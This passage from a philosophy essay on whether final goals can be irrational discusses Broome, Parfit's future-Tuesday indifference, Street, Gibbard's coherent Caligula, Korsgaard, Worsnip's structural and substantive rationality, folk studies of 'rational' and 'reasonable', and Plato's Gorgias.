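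3. So if agents may describe outcomes as finely as they like, no pattern of choice is ever intransitive, and the requirement of transitivity is empty.
4. To give the requirement content, one must hold either that some differences do not make two outcomes, or that rationality requires people to be indifferent between some outcomes that do differ.
5. Either way, one must say which differences can make it rational to prefer one outcome to another. That rules out some preferences by themselves, whatever else the agent prefers.
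6. A moderate Humean cannot rule out any preference by itself.

Broome concludes, in a passage that Mamou quotes, that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Broome himself holds that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier and ties justifiers to how good the outcomes are. If it really is cowardly to stay at home when one could be mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier. Herb presumably has none, but the boundary is hard to draw. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly makes home a worse outcome, it is unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't do the same for Fiat. Settling this requires deciding which feelings it is reasonable to act on. That is a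 difficulty for Broome's positive proposal, but it also illustrates his point against Humeans, since the decision is about the content of preferences.

The money pump can't settle the question either. Suppose Maurice has a place on a mountaineering trip. He pays to go to Rome instead, and then pays to stay at home instead. A trader now offers him the mountains again. Refusing them to stay at home would be cowardly, so he pays to go. He is back where he started, although his preferences are transitive over the four outcomes: the mountains, Rome, staying at home, and staying at home after refusing the mountains. Broome thought the last offer unfair because it changed what staying at home amounted to, as though the trader had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knew nothing Maurice didn't, and that if transitive preferences don't protect people from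 this kind of trading, the money pump is no reason to have them.

### Three ways out for the Humean

Filipović and Mamou both discuss a reply from James Dreier's article *Rational preference* (1996). Dreier points out that Maurice's four outcomes create new comparisons. Since Maurice prefers home (Rome refused) to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, transitivity requires him to prefer home (Rome refused) to the mountains. He can never face that choice, because if the mountains are on offer, staying home means refusing them. But he can imagine it by asking whether he would stay home if there were nothing cowardly about it. If he would not, or if he never cared about cowardice, his preferences are intransitive after all. Transitivity therefore still rules out some sets of preferences, and Dreier shows this without claiming which differences ought to matter.

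Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too, as long as he prefers Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen and has suitable preferences about the other imaginary choices. That is true, but if a high return is Herb's only aim, a moderate Humean can still fault him for choosing badly by that aim, because the other shares on offer make no difference to what Fiat will earn. If he also hates certain pairings for their own sake, the Humean will consider him odd but not irrational.

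The drawback of Dreier's reply is that a critic could never tell from a person's choices alone that he was inconsistent. The critic would also need to know what the person would prefer in situations that cannot arise. The reply does not refute Broome's claim that a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of *practical* preferences, meaning preferences between options one could actually face.

Mamou thinks Broome's argument is misdirected, because decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice may say that the description with three outcomes is complete, or that the one with four is, but he can't say both. Once he has chosen, his preferences are either transitive or not. The question of which descriptions are acceptable belongs to some other theory, and the moderate Humean as such has no position on it. This stops people from switching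 descriptions to escape criticism, but it doesn't help with someone like Herb, who has cared about the pairings all along. Mamou also accepts that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at the earlier stage of deciding how to describe the choice.

Filipović would keep the plain description, in which home is the same option whatever the alternative, and give up the idea that everyone's preferences must be transitive in every situation. Maurice then has cyclic preferences without being irrational. A Humean could agree, but she would need to explain why other cycles are irrational, and it is hard to see how she could do that without considering people's reasons for them.

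Dreier's reply is the most promising of the three, because coherence was always about what people want as well as what they choose. If it works, the moderate Humean can keep transitivity as a real requirement, though she will seldom be able to prove that anyone has broken it. If it fails, she has to accept some judgements about the content of preferences, though these might be modest. For example, a rule against caring which other shares are on offer would not imply that the madman is wrong to want a nuclear war.

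### Means that become ends

Moderate Humeans also recognise a requirement about means. As Broome states it, if someone prefers the result of action A to the result of action B, and has no intrinsic preference between the two actions, it is irrational for her to prefer B to A. The condition about intrinsic preference matters because people often come to care about the means themselves.

John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that money is worth only what it will buy, yet people come to want it for itself, and often want to have it more than they want to spend it. The sociologist Robert Merton described something similar among officials in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). They learn rules as a way of serving the public, then treat obedience to the rules as the point of the job, even when it prevents them from helping anyone. Merton called this the displacement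 of goals.

Wanting a means for its own sake is a fault only when it defeats the goal the means once served. Someone who takes up running for her health may end up running for pleasure, and nobody would criticise her for it unless she insisted on running with an injured knee.

A man saves for thirty years so that he and his wife can travel in retirement. When they retire, he can't bear to see the balance fall, so they stay at home. If he still regards the money purely as a way to travel, he violates Broome's requirement, because he prefers the action with the worse result and doesn't value the action itself. If he has come to value the balance for its own sake but still wants the journey more, he is like Korsgaard's Howard, who refuses the injections that would save his life. If he now wants the balance more than the journey, he has a new final goal and is pursuing it very well. His wife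 can complain that it has kept him from achieving the old one, and that he has broken a promise to her, but she can't show that he is incoherent.

### Desires that would survive the facts

She might still ask whether he would go on loving his bank balance if he thought clearly about it. The American philosopher Richard Brandt turned this question into a general test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the right moments. Nobody may praise or scold the person or use evaluative language during the process, because Brandt wanted only the facts to affect which desires survive.

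Hume had allowed that a passion tends to disappear when a person loses the false belief behind it. Brandt's test also covers aversions that don't depend on a false belief. Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was four, and she has avoided dogs ever since. She knows that most dogs are harmless, so she has no false belief to correct, but her aversion might fade if she dwelt on what she knows whenever she met one. If it would, the aversion is irrational by Brandt's test.

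Some philosophers and economists use a similar test to define what is good for a person. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) illustrates its appeal with his own preference for brushing his teeth thoroughly. He did it for the sake of his dental health, until his dentist began hinting that he was wearing his teeth out. If the dentist was right, what he preferred was worse for him. So people who identify a person's good with her preferences usually mean the preferences she would have in ideal conditions. Those conditions include being well informed, and most people add being in a rational frame of mind. That addition is risky, because if "rational" only means coherent, it adds nothing beyond the requirements of consistency, and if it means wanting sensible things, the test already contains a view about which goals are good.

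An example from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shows how little the test can do without such a view. A man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass, though he is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls thought that we would first look for some other explanation, perhaps that the man dislikes company and counts grass to avoid it. Counting would then be a means, and clear thought might lead him to give it up. But suppose that he simply enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and that learning everything about music and friendship would not change this. Rawls accepted that counting grass is then this man's good, and that a rational plan for his life would centre on it.

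Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, uses the grass counter against the Humean view. She finds his goal patently irrational, in some sense that Humeans cannot explain, and she says the same of the last years of the tycoon Howard Hughes, who wanted to lie drugged in a dark, sealed room, watch old films, avoid all human contact and accumulate land and money. The grass counter is the harder case for Brandt because his head is already clear, whereas Hughes's wishes may well have depended on the drugs and might have changed without them. A Humean can pity the grass counter and call his life impoverished without saying that he has made a mistake. Those who share Piper's reaction will think this response leaves something out, but they can't tell what from the example alone.

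Brandt's test also gives some odd results. A surgeon who vividly pictured every operation that had ever killed a patient might lose her wish to operate, even if everything she pictured was true, but that would hardly show that her wish was irrational. And a prejudice learned in early childhood may be too deep for any number of facts to shift, in which case it passes the test. How a desire responds to information depends partly on how entrenched it is, which is different from how reasonable it is.

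### How a desire was formed

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster looked instead at where desires come from. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he distinguished thin from broad rationality. In the thin sense, an agent is rational if his beliefs and his desires are each consistent and he acts as he does because of them. In the broad sense, his beliefs must also rest on the evidence and his desires must be autonomous, roughly meaning that they are his own and not produced by forces he is unaware of.

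*Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his *belief* about the grapes, but Elster was more interested in people whose desires change to fit what they can get. Suppose that the law bars a woman from university, and she comes to have no wish to study. Her desires may be consistent, and she may know a lot about universities. On Elster's view, her lack of interest is still suspect if it developed, without her noticing, because study was impossible. He contrasted this with deliberate character planning, in which someone who knows that she can't have a thing trains herself to stop wanting it. The two women may end up with the same desires and differ only in how they came to have them. If the law changed and the first woman still had no wish to study, that would be good evidence that the ban was not what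 was keeping her away.

How someone came to have a goal does not determine whether the goal is good. A boy who takes up the piano because he can't get into the football team may have found the best thing in his life, and a person can come to want revenge while fully aware of what it involves.

Autonomy is also hard to define without a view about which influences are good. All desires have causes, and Elster gave no full definition separating the acceptable causes from the rest. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a person acts freely when she is moved by a desire that she wants to be moved by. Piper objects in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that the same question then arises about this second desire, the desire to be moved by the first. If a still higher desire has to approve it, the series never ends, and if nothing does, it is unclear why the second desire should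 have authority over the first.

### Goals that pass every test

If Brandt or Elster is right, the no-standard claim is false as it stands. The woman who avoids dogs may want to avoid them for its own sake, in which case her goal is final and fails Brandt's test of rationality. A Humean could deny that Brandt's test, or Elster's, is a test of rationality. Or the Humean could defend a narrower claim, that no final goal is irrational because of its content. On this claim, a fully rational person could have any final goal.

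Most of these criticisms don't count against the narrower claim. One person might have a goal through confusion, ignorance or lack of alternatives, but someone coherent and well informed, with plenty of choice, might have the same goal. The grass counter could be such a person. So, it seems, could Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't mind any pain that will come on a future Tuesday, or a consistent Caligula who wants only to make others suffer. Broome's argument is the exception, because a rule against basing preferences on certain differences would apply to everyone, whatever else they wanted, and so would be a standard for the content of final preferences.

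But even if a Humean can answer Broome, the narrower claim does not follow. These tests do not address what is worth wanting, so a Kantian or a value-based theorist can accept all of them and still hold that the consistent Caligula has no reason to do what he most wants.

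## Consistent goals that are absurd or cruel

Many people are unsure what to think of the grass counter, partly because his hobby hurts nobody. Philosophers who believe a goal can be irrational even when it fits everything else a person wants have looked for a clearer example. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described the best-known one in 1984.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares greatly about how pleasant or painful his future experiences will be. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pleasures or pains on future Tuesdays. Once it is Tuesday, he cares about what he feels in the normal way. So if he needs an operation, he will choose an agonising one next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, and he will presumably regret the choice when Tuesday comes.

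Parfit ruled out the obvious explanations for the man's preference. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who suffers. He also knows that Tuesday is only a division of the calendar, and he has no religious or other belief that makes the day special. Hume could not call the man's preference unreasonable, because it doesn't rest on a false belief. We can also suppose that it would pass Brandt's test, however vividly the man pictured the operation.

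Parfit's argument that the preference is irrational in itself has four steps:

1. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on another day only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.
2. The fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
3. So he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. Preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.

None of these steps depends on what else the man wants. Parfit used "irrational" for anything open to rational criticism, so he wasn't claiming the man is mad or confused.

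Parfit thought that many odd desires are not irrational. He loved cold showers, which other people hate, and he considered neither attitude irrational. Someone who chooses the worse of two pains as a penance, or to toughen himself, has at least some reason for his choice. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has no such reason, because he draws an arbitrary line between pains that are equally bad.

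Parfit compared him with two other imaginary people. One cares equally about everything in his next twelve months and half as much about everything after that, so he would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. The other gives generously to people within a mile of his home and cares little about anyone further away. Both are crude versions of common attitudes, since many people care more about the near future and about their own community. This resemblance makes it harder to dismiss the Tuesday case as too fanciful.

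A Humean will probably challenge the second step. On a desire-based theory, a person's reasons to avoid a pain come from his wish to avoid it, and this man has no wish to avoid pain on future Tuesdays. The Humean might add that he will have the wish when Tuesday comes, and that this gives him a reason now. But then she has to explain why a desire he doesn't yet have should matter to him today. If she answers that everyone ought to care about their own future desires, she has accepted a rational requirement about what to want.

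The man cares which day it is, so two cases that differ only in the day are not alike to him, and treating them differently does not make him incoherent. A critic who says the day shouldn't matter is judging which differences can justify a preference. Broome thought a moderate Humean would have to make the same kind of judgement about Herb and his car shares.

### Street's defence

The philosopher Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own evaluative attitudes, so someone whose attitudes are perfectly consistent is not making a mistake, however eccentric he is. She thinks Parfit's man seems irrational because people don't imagine him in enough detail. Richard Chappell summarises and disputes her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

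Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so he is calm about the operation on Monday but desperate to escape it on Tuesday. His earlier self might even have to plot against his Tuesday self to make sure the operation goes ahead. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. Some of our unease may then come from the thought that one agent is making another suffer against his will.

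In the second version, the man doesn't mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls him Indy and gives him a bizarre evolutionary history that makes him regularly become detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the heat of coals. He still feels the pain, but he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Street argues that once we picture him in this much detail, it is no longer obviously irrational for him to book his operation for a Tuesday.

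Chappell objects that Indy doesn't have the preference that Parfit described. Indy avoids suffering like anyone else, but pain doesn't make him suffer on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Chappell then offers him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, with his detachment switched off, and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sensible but was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

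This is a good objection to the example. Parfit's description excludes Indy, because Parfit's man cares about his pain in the normal way on Tuesdays. But Street's theory does not depend on Indy. She can say that someone who knowingly chooses the intense suffering will have a dreadful Tuesday but has still made no mistake by any standard he accepts. Chappell answers that the choice seems irrational anyway, which is an appeal to intuition.

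The two sides can agree about how much the operation will hurt and about everything the man believes and wants, yet disagree about whether the agony of an experience counts against it for someone who does not now mind. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit considered this the deepest disagreement between desire-based and value-based theories. He pointed out that the theories partly agree on most questions about how to *act*, because people mostly want things that are in some way worth having. But on a value-based theory, what a desire is for can also give us reasons to *have* it. A desire-based theorist can allow that a desire is useful, but she can't say that agony is worth avoiding regardless of what anyone wants.

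Neither side can prove its case from premises that the other accepts. Still, the example is a problem for Humeans. They must say that a man who chooses agony over a mild pain, gains nothing by it and knows all this has made no error, which is very hard to believe.

### The coherent Caligula

The Tuesday man hurts only himself, so someone who thinks him irrational need not think the same of cruel people. Parfit himself wrote that having no concern for others may be deplorable without being irrational.

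In *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), the philosopher Allan Gibbard uses the Roman emperor Caligula, notorious for his cruelty, as an example. Gibbard's Caligula aims solely to make other people suffer as much as possible, and his attitudes are ideally coherent. We can also suppose that he is well informed, and that picturing his victims' pain in detail only makes him more eager to cause it.

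Parfit's argument about the Tuesday man doesn't apply directly to Caligula, because Caligula doesn't choose the worse of two pains for himself and his goal doesn't depend on an arbitrary date or distance. Unless Plato was right that injustice harms the person who does it, Caligula may have nothing to regret. A critic who thinks his goal is contrary to reason therefore has to say that other people's suffering is a reason *for him* to stop, or find an incoherence that he has missed.

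### What could anyone say to him?

Foot's villain could be this Caligula. She called him villainous but not inconsistent. She wrote that if there is no reason to follow morality, a person may reasonably refuse to follow it, just as he may refuse to follow etiquette. She later changed her mind and argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that someone who disregards moral considerations is defective in practical rationality.

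Williams's *Internal and External Reasons*, the source of the example of the man who mistakes petrol for gin, argues more generally that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from what he already cares about. The route can start from loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as cravings, and deliberation includes imagination and the correction of false beliefs. So people can have reasons they haven't noticed.

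Williams later gave the example of a man who treats his wife badly. When told that he has a reason to be nicer to her because she is his wife, he says he doesn't care. If he has some buried affection or a wish to think well of himself, he may be able to reason from that to treating her better, and so have a reason to do it. If he has nothing of the kind, Williams thought we could call him selfish or brutal but couldn't truthfully say he has a reason to change. He called it "bluff" to suggest that such a person must be irrational.

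Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, reconstructs the main argument for this theory. In outline:

1. If someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for that reason to explain his doing it.
2. A reason that has nothing to do with his motives could explain his action only if he came to believe that he had it.
3. If he did have such a reason, then deliberating rationally would lead him to be motivated by it, whatever he had wanted before.
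4. But rational deliberation can produce a new motive only out of motives that a person already has.
5. So nobody has reasons that are independent of his existing motives.

Caligula has some reasons to restrain himself. Officers of his own guard killed the historical Caligula, and a more careful tyrant would have been cruel in ways that didn't endanger him. But these are reasons to protect himself so that he can go on hurting people. On Williams's theory, he has no reason to spare anyone for the victim's sake.

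The fourth step is the most doubtful. People come to care about things that meant nothing to them before, sometimes by getting to know a person or listening repeatedly to a piece of music. The philosopher John McDowell argued that such a change might be more like a conversion than reasoning, and that the person might still end up seeing correctly what he had missed. If so, there could be a reason for Caligula to stop that no argument would bring him to recognise.

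### From his own humanity to everyone's

Some Kantians aim to show that Caligula is already committed to respecting his victims. Korsgaard made the best-known attempt in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons they can endorse.
2. They find these reasons in some conception of themselves, for example as a parent, a citizen or an emperor.
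3. A person can give up any one of these identities, but cannot act at all without having some identity.
4. So anyone who treats such an identity as a source of reasons must value being the kind of creature that needs one. Korsgaard calls this valuing one's own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, in that one person's reasons have a claim on others.
6. So anyone who values her own humanity must value everyone's.

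For the fifth step she drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language only one person could understand. If you torment a stranger and he calls on you to stop, you can't help hearing his words as a reason rather than mere noise, and you have to respond to that reason, even if only by ignoring it.

Gibbard objected that a person can consistently value his own humanity without valuing everyone else's. Caligula can value his own and admit that his victims value theirs. He understands why they beg, and may enjoy it. A chess player likewise understands why her opponent wants to save his queen, but that gives her no reason to help him. Consistency does require Caligula to apply the same principle to other people. If his ends give him reason to torture them, he must accept that their ends give them reason to resist, and that someone with ends like his would have reason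 to torture him. He can accept all of this and still torture people, while taking more care to protect himself.

Korsgaard could reply that this response wrongly assumes each person's reasons are private. But then her fifth step already contains the claim that the victim's plea is a reason for Caligula, so a critic who doubts that claim will also doubt the step. Her point about language shows that Caligula must *understand* the plea, but not that he must give it any weight.

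Julia Markovits's *Moral Reason* (2014), which Worsnip discusses at length, contains an argument that does without public reasons. Suppose that having humanity as an end means respecting it in everyone. Worsnip sets out the argument in three premises:

- Anyone who lacks humanity as an end is incoherent.
- Every immoral act frustrates the end of humanity.
- Anyone who intentionally frustrates her own ends is incoherent.

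If these are all true, intentional wrongdoers are always incoherent, because they either have the end and frustrate it or don't have it at all. The first premise needs the most defence. Markovits supports it by starting from an ordinary goal, such as flossing, and asking what makes it worth having. She argues that it is incoherent to value flossing without valuing healthy teeth, healthy teeth without valuing being free of pain or living longer, those without valuing oneself, and oneself without valuing humanity. On her argument, any other goal would also require valuing humanity.

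Worsnip answers that none of these combinations is incoherent. If someone valued flossing for its own sake, we would think him mistaken, but only because we believe that the one good reason to floss is to have healthy teeth, and that is a judgement about reasons. Worsnip's general principle, CONSTRAINT, is that judgements about coherence must not depend on judgements about what there is good reason to want or believe. Someone who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but sales taxes are legitimate is incoherent, and people can see this whatever they think about tax.

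A combination of attitudes can be bad without being incoherent, though the two faults are easy to confuse. Worsnip imagines someone who plans to propose marriage tonight and also to watch a gory horror film with the same partner. The plans are a terrible combination, though each is fine alone. But the person need not be incoherent, since he may sincerely think they would make a wonderful evening. Caligula's combination of valuing himself and not valuing others could be bad in a similar way.

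Markovits might use a looser notion of coherence, but this would defeat her purpose. She wants to start from standards that people accept even when they disagree about reasons, and show that those standards lead to morality. If her standards of coherence depend on disputed views about reasons, they can't settle the dispute. Korsgaard has the same problem if she means to show that Caligula is incoherent by standards he already accepts.

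### Worsnip's moderate view

If the Kantian arguments fail, it may seem that Foot was right after all. Worsnip thinks that both sides go wrong by treating irrationality as one thing. Everyone agrees that immoral people are *sometimes* irrational, as when a man breaks a promise and so wrecks his own plans. The dispute is about whether immorality is irrational as such, and Worsnip states the idea in two claims:

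- BEARING: leaving aside cases of non-culpable ignorance, moral considerations always bear on what it is rational to do or intend.
- INVOLVEMENT: leaving aside the same cases, grossly immoral conduct always involves irrationality.

He calls an act "grossly" immoral when the moral considerations against it outweigh all other considerations in its favour. This lets him stay neutral about whether moral considerations always outweigh others.

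The exception for ignorance follows from the case of Lois, who isn't irrational to eat fish that she can't know is contaminated. Worsnip suggests that the same may go for moral ignorance, as long as the person's evidence really is misleading. The exception doesn't cover someone who is simply insensitive to what matters. He points out that if any moral ignorance were an excuse, people could be irrational only for violating their own moral standards, which is a much weaker claim. Caligula has no misleading evidence. He knows exactly what he is doing to his victims and doesn't regard it as a reason to stop.

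Worsnip thinks both claims are true of substantive rationality and false of structural rationality. A grossly immoral person fails to respond to reasons she has, but she may be perfectly coherent. The table applies this view to Caligula and several other cases, two of which come from Worsnip. One is a flat-earther who explains away all the scientific evidence as a conspiracy. The other is Villanelle, a killer who intends to murder a woman in the most violent way, believes this requires a cleaver, and does not intend to use one.

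| Person | Structurally irrational? | Substantively irrational? |
|---|---|---|
| Caligula | No | Yes |
| The flat-earther | No | Yes |
| Villanelle | Yes | Yes |
| Lois | No | No |

Worsnip uses the distinction against Foot. He reads her as arguing that if everyone had reason to obey morality, it would be irrational to violate it. Since violating it is not always irrational, she concludes that not everyone has reason to obey it. The first premise is plausible if "irrational" means failing to respond to one's reasons. But Foot supports the second by saying that irrational people defeat their own purposes, which is a kind of incoherence. No single meaning of "irrational" makes both premises plausible without further argument.

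He makes the same charge against Williams. Williams's claim that it would be bluff to call the selfish man irrational sounds right only if it means that the man need not be incoherent. The longer argument has the same fault, because "rational deliberation" could mean either making one's attitudes cohere or responding correctly to reasons. Someone who believes in reasons independent of motives should reject step 3 on the first reading, since she never claimed that coherence alone would lead a person to those reasons. On the second, she should reject step 4, since responding correctly to a reason may involve acquiring a new motive.

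Worsnip also argues that Foot and Williams misdiagnose their own intuition. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of what animals suffer. Ben strongly wants to avoid doing anything wrong. He knows how much animals suffer, but he believes, without good evidence, that their suffering matters little, and so he eats meat. In one sense, Ben isn't irrational. A desire-based theorist can't explain this by saying that he has no reason to stop, since stopping would serve his desire to avoid doing wrong. The better explanation is that Ben is coherent. Coherence also explains why Caligula doesn't strike us as irrational, so our reaction to Caligula is not evidence that he lacks reasons.

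The charge against Foot seems correct, so the possibility of a coherent villain doesn't by itself show that he has no reason to reform. But the charge doesn't refute the desire-based theory. A Humean can accept that there are two kinds of rationality and still say that Caligula is irrational in neither way, because his victims' suffering gives him no reason.

### How people use "rational" and "reasonable"

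Worsnip leaves open why people readily call a coherent flat-earther irrational but hesitate to say the same of a coherent villain. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, which investigated what people mean by "rational" and "reasonable".

The researchers began by asking 239 people online to write down the first three characteristics that came to mind when they thought of people who behave rationally, and of people who behave reasonably. The answers overlapped, but participants more often described rational people as logical and unemotional, and reasonable people as moral and considerate. The researchers then searched over 5 billion words of online news and classified the 100 nouns that most often followed "rational" and the 100 that most often followed "reasonable". They found similar differences in soap operas, American Supreme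 Court opinions, and Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts.

Most of the experiments used economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of a sum such as $10 to share with a stranger, who has to accept the offer. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants predicted how rational and reasonable people would play, and in some experiments they played the games themselves. In one of these, 1,116 participants played the Dictator Game after recalling a time when they had acted either rationally or reasonably.

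| Finding | "Rational" | "Reasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns after the word that concerned individuals or abstractions (news) | 33% | 6% |
| Nouns after the word that concerned social or other context (news) | 4% | 40% |
| Participants who expected such a person to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 190 of 387 | 303 of 387 |
| Average offer after recalling such an action | $3.96 | $4.28 |
| Participants who offered nothing after recalling such an action | 14% | 10% |

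Grossmann and colleagues also asked people whom they would want to act for them in games, negotiations and legal disputes. People generally wanted a rational agent for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side. In Pakistan, street merchants and rural people who lived mostly by barter expected reasonable people to share more than rational people would, but the difference among bank employees was small and not statistically significant.

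Participants distinguished "reasonable" from "kind". When a player had cooperated and the other player had not, they thought it rational and reasonable, but not kind, for her to defect in the next round. "Reasonable" also seems to imply thought as well as warmth. In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025), 465 people rated rational and reasonable people on 28 characteristics. They considered both thoughtful, but rated rational people as more analytical and objective, and reasonable people as more understanding and caring.

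These results may help to explain why Foot's remark sounds right. If "rational" suggests skill at getting what one wants, Caligula is rational, and English speakers can condemn him with other words, such as "unreasonable". When they talk about belief, they seem more willing to use "irrational" for failing to respond to evidence. This explanation is speculative, because the studies did not ask about people with cruel goals. "Reasonable" also doesn't mean "substantively rational", since people connect it with social norms and fairness, whereas substantive rationality covers every kind of reason. Participants also assumed that a rational person would be rather selfish, but Humeans think that someone who most wants to help strangers is rational to give all the money away. How people use these words can't settle whether Caligula has a reason to stop.

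### Is ignoring a moral reason irrational?

Even someone who believes that Caligula has such a reason might deny that he is irrational to ignore it. Errol Lord holds that rationality requires people to respond to a reason only if they possess it, and that possessing a reason involves knowing how to use it. Someone with no disposition to act on a reason doesn't know how to use it, so Lord accepts that an amoralist need not be irrational. Worsnip replies that the flat-earther isn't disposed to believe scientists either, and that it would be strange to excuse him for that. If anything, someone with no disposition to respond to a reason seems rationally worse off than someone who has one and occasionally fails to use it.

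Kiesewetter instead thinks that someone is irrational only if her attitudes *guarantee* a failure to respond to reasons, meaning that no possible situation could justify them all. Parfit's man is irrational by this test, because no evidence could support indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. Most immoral intentions are not irrational by this test. For example, starting a nuclear war could, in extraordinary circumstances, prevent something even worse, so the intention to start one is not irrational even when those circumstances don't exist.

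Worsnip finds this hard to accept, because the test depends on whether an intention could ever be justified, not on how bad it actually is. The flat-earther also passes, since there could have been good evidence that the earth was flat. More villains may fail the test than Kiesewetter intended. There might be some possible emergency in which one ought to torture a person, but presumably none in which one ought to do it for fun. Caligula wants others' suffering for its own sake, so his goal may fail the test too.

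Other philosophers doubt that there are two kinds of rationality. Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain that Ralph Wedgwood, for example, thinks the two are ultimately the same. If rationality requires us to respond only to reasons that our evidence makes available, and our evidence consists of our own mental states, then responding to reasons is a way of making those states fit together. On this view, Caligula might be incoherent after all, because his intention would clash with his awareness of his victims' pain.

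Defenders of the distinction reply that someone who honestly overrates her evidence, as the lucky poisoner did, has no conflict among her attitudes. Similarly, Caligula doesn't think his victims' pain counts against what he is doing. We could stretch the word "incoherent" to cover him, but we would first have to know that their pain is a reason for him. Wedgwood's view describes Caligula's failure differently, but it doesn't provide an independent way to show that he has failed.

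### Whether Caligula has the reasons

Worsnip admits that he has not proved that morality gives everyone reasons, but he thinks this should be the default view. Foot and Williams both accept that a villain is doing wrong, so they should explain why the facts that make his conduct wrong don't also give him a reason to stop. In Worsnip's view, they can't simply say that reasons independent of desire would be mysterious, because they already accept moral requirements that are independent of desire.

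Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette begins to explain this. Few would say that the rule about third-person invitations gives people who don't care about it a reason to follow it, so there can be requirements without reasons. Worsnip prefers to compare morality with the standards for belief, where requirements seem to come with reasons. Each comparison fits some features of morality, but choosing between them already involves taking a view on whether Caligula has a reason to stop.

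Worsnip compares Caligula to a flat-earther. According to Worsnip, both know a fact that should change their minds, and both fail to treat it as a reason. Hume would have replied that evidence can show a belief to be mistaken, but not a desire to hurt people. The analogy works only if desires can be judged by some standard other than whether they represent the world correctly.

Distinguishing two kinds of rationality narrows the dispute. Both sides can agree that a coherent Caligula is possible, but they still disagree about whether his victims' suffering is a reason for him to stop. That question is about what is worth wanting and doing, so examining how well his attitudes fit together cannot answer it.

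Many people who hesitate over Caligula are sure that Parfit's Tuesday man has a reason to avoid agony next Tuesday. If they are right, some reasons don't come from what a person now cares about, and Caligula's indifference is not enough to show that he has no reason to stop. The view that each person has such reasons only about his *own* pain would need a separate defence, since it no longer follows from the general claim that reasons depend on desires. Street avoids the problem by holding that neither man makes a mistake, and a Humean who wants to keep the no-standard claim has to agree with her about both.

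## Plato's argument that tyrants do not do what they want

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates argues that tyrants have less power than anyone else in their cities, because they do almost nothing they want to do. Philosophers who think that Caligula's goal is contrary to reason usually accept that he is good at pursuing it, but if Socrates is right, nobody can judge how effective a tyrant is without first judging whether his goals are worth achieving.

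Socrates is arguing with Polus, a young follower of the orator Gorgias. Polus admires orators because he thinks that they, like tyrants, can kill, rob or banish anyone they please. Socrates gives an answer that Polus finds monstrous. He says that tyrants do whatever they think best, but that Polus is wrong to equate this with doing what they want.

### The argument

In outline, Socrates argues as follows:

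1. When someone does one thing for the sake of another, he wants the second thing, not the first.
2. Tyrants kill and banish people for the sake of something else, because they think they will be better off.
3. What people want in such cases is something good, such as wisdom, health or wealth.
4. So a tyrant wants to kill or banish someone only if doing so is beneficial.
5. If he thinks it is beneficial but it is actually harmful, he does what he thinks best but not what he wants.
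6. Power is the ability to do what one wants, and it is good for whoever has it.
7. So a tyrant who makes this mistake does not have great power, even if he can kill anyone he likes.

Socrates supports the first step with examples. A patient takes painful medicine because he wants to be healthy, and a merchant risks a sea voyage because he wants to be rich, but neither wants the pain or the danger. The fourth step allows that people sometimes want the means, which may seem to contradict the first. Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, replies that Socrates denies only that people want the means *for their own sake*, so a killing can be a tyrant's instrumental goal without being his final goal.

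The argument therefore doesn't cover the coherent Caligula, who wants his victims' suffering for its own sake. Wolfsdorf thinks this is no objection to Socrates, because the tyrants Polus has in mind don't kill for the sake of killing, and Polus is attracted by their freedom, not the bloodshed.

The difference between doing what one thinks best and doing what one wants is also less strange than Polus supposes. The mistaken physician did what she thought best when she gave her patient the contents of the bottle, but she did not do what she wanted, which was to cure him. A tyrant fails in the same way if he banishes a popular general to make his throne safer and so provokes the army to revolt. Hume could agree, since he accepted that false beliefs lead people to choose the wrong means. Nothing so far implies that there is anything wrong with wanting a safe throne.

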